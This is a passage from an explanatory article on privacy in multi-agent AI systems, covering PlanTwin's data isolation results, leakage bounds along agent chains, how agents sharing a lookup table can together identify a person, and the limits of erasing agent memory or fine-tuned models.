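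Separate budgets for each object also don't account for what the objects reveal together, as the health table and the lookup do. The large budget deduction for links helps only when the software itself reveals the link, and here the shared staff codes already provide it.

PlanTwin keeps raw data away from the planner with little loss in plan quality. In 60 synthetic tasks, none of the planted secrets, such as passwords and personal details, reached the cloud. A filter that removed recognisable personal data let through 16.5% of them. Plan quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.81 with one of the planning models, compared with 0.84 when that model saw everything. These leak figures count only secrets that appear in what the planner receives, not what it could infer from the descriptions.

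### Leakage along a chain of agents

A company may split a task among several agents and limit each one's output. The bound on such chains by Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, which Lahjouji and Colaco cite, also allows a different limit for each agent. If agent i may reveal at most εᵢ about its own private data, the final output of N agents reveals at most:

2ᴺ⁻¹ε₁ + 2ᴺ⁻²ε₂ + … + εₙ, where n = N

In a chain of five agents, the first agent's leakage counts 16 times as much as the last agent's. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri conclude that early agents need the strictest limits, and they train agents with a penalty for revealing private data at each stage.

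The doubling may overstate the leakage. If each agent's private and public inputs are independent of everything earlier agents used, the chain rule for mutual information splits the last output's total leakage into two parts. The first is what the output reveals about the last agent's data, which is at most εₙ. The second is what it reveals about earlier agents' data once the last agent's data are known. This can't exceed what the previous output revealed, because the last agent learned about the earlier data only from that output. Repeating the argument back along the chain gives a bound of ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ, or 5ε instead of 31ε for five agents with the same ε.

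A more serious problem arises when the agents' inputs are related. In the two-person company, one agent could report the code on the flagged row, which doesn't reveal who is ill. A second agent with the lookup could turn that code into a name. If the lookup counts as public, neither agent's output reveals anything about that agent's private data, so both limits could be zero, yet the final answer identifies the flagged employee. The theorem doesn't cover this chain because it assumes that later outputs depend on earlier data only through the message passed along, and the lookup is a second connection between them.

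The company therefore can't rely on separate limits for each agent when the views come from one staff table. No existing framework combines the protections at different steps, such as a privacy budget for one query and an access check for another, into one guarantee for the whole task. Lahjouji and Colaco consider this the most important technical gap in the field.

### Erasing memory and starting again

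A fresh session with an empty memory limits what an agent can combine. Reading the health table doesn't change a model's weights, so an agent that finishes HR's task and loses its context no longer has the record of which codes have flags. If it then starts the mailroom's task with only the lookup, it can't identify anyone. This protection holds only if the new session can't reach the rows another way, such as through a saved file, a log or a permission that still works.

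Data is hard to erase completely once an agent has stored it. In their survey, Lahjouji and Colaco found no mechanism that deletes or revokes data already written to an agent's memory or search index. Deleting the original note isn't enough, because summaries and cached answers may contain the same fact. Disclosure contracts reduce the problem by preventing storage and by checking a message's expiry date each time someone retrieves it.

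Training is harder to undo. If the company trains the agent's model further on HR files, which is called fine-tuning, the model may repeat their contents in any session, even if its memory is empty. Bhatt and colleagues therefore let a person use a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document in its training data. Microsoft uses a version of this rule in Copilot Tuning, a product that lets companies train models on their own files.

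Erasing the agent's memory also does not erase what people have already read in its answers, so the company can clear the memory every night but has to keep the ledger.
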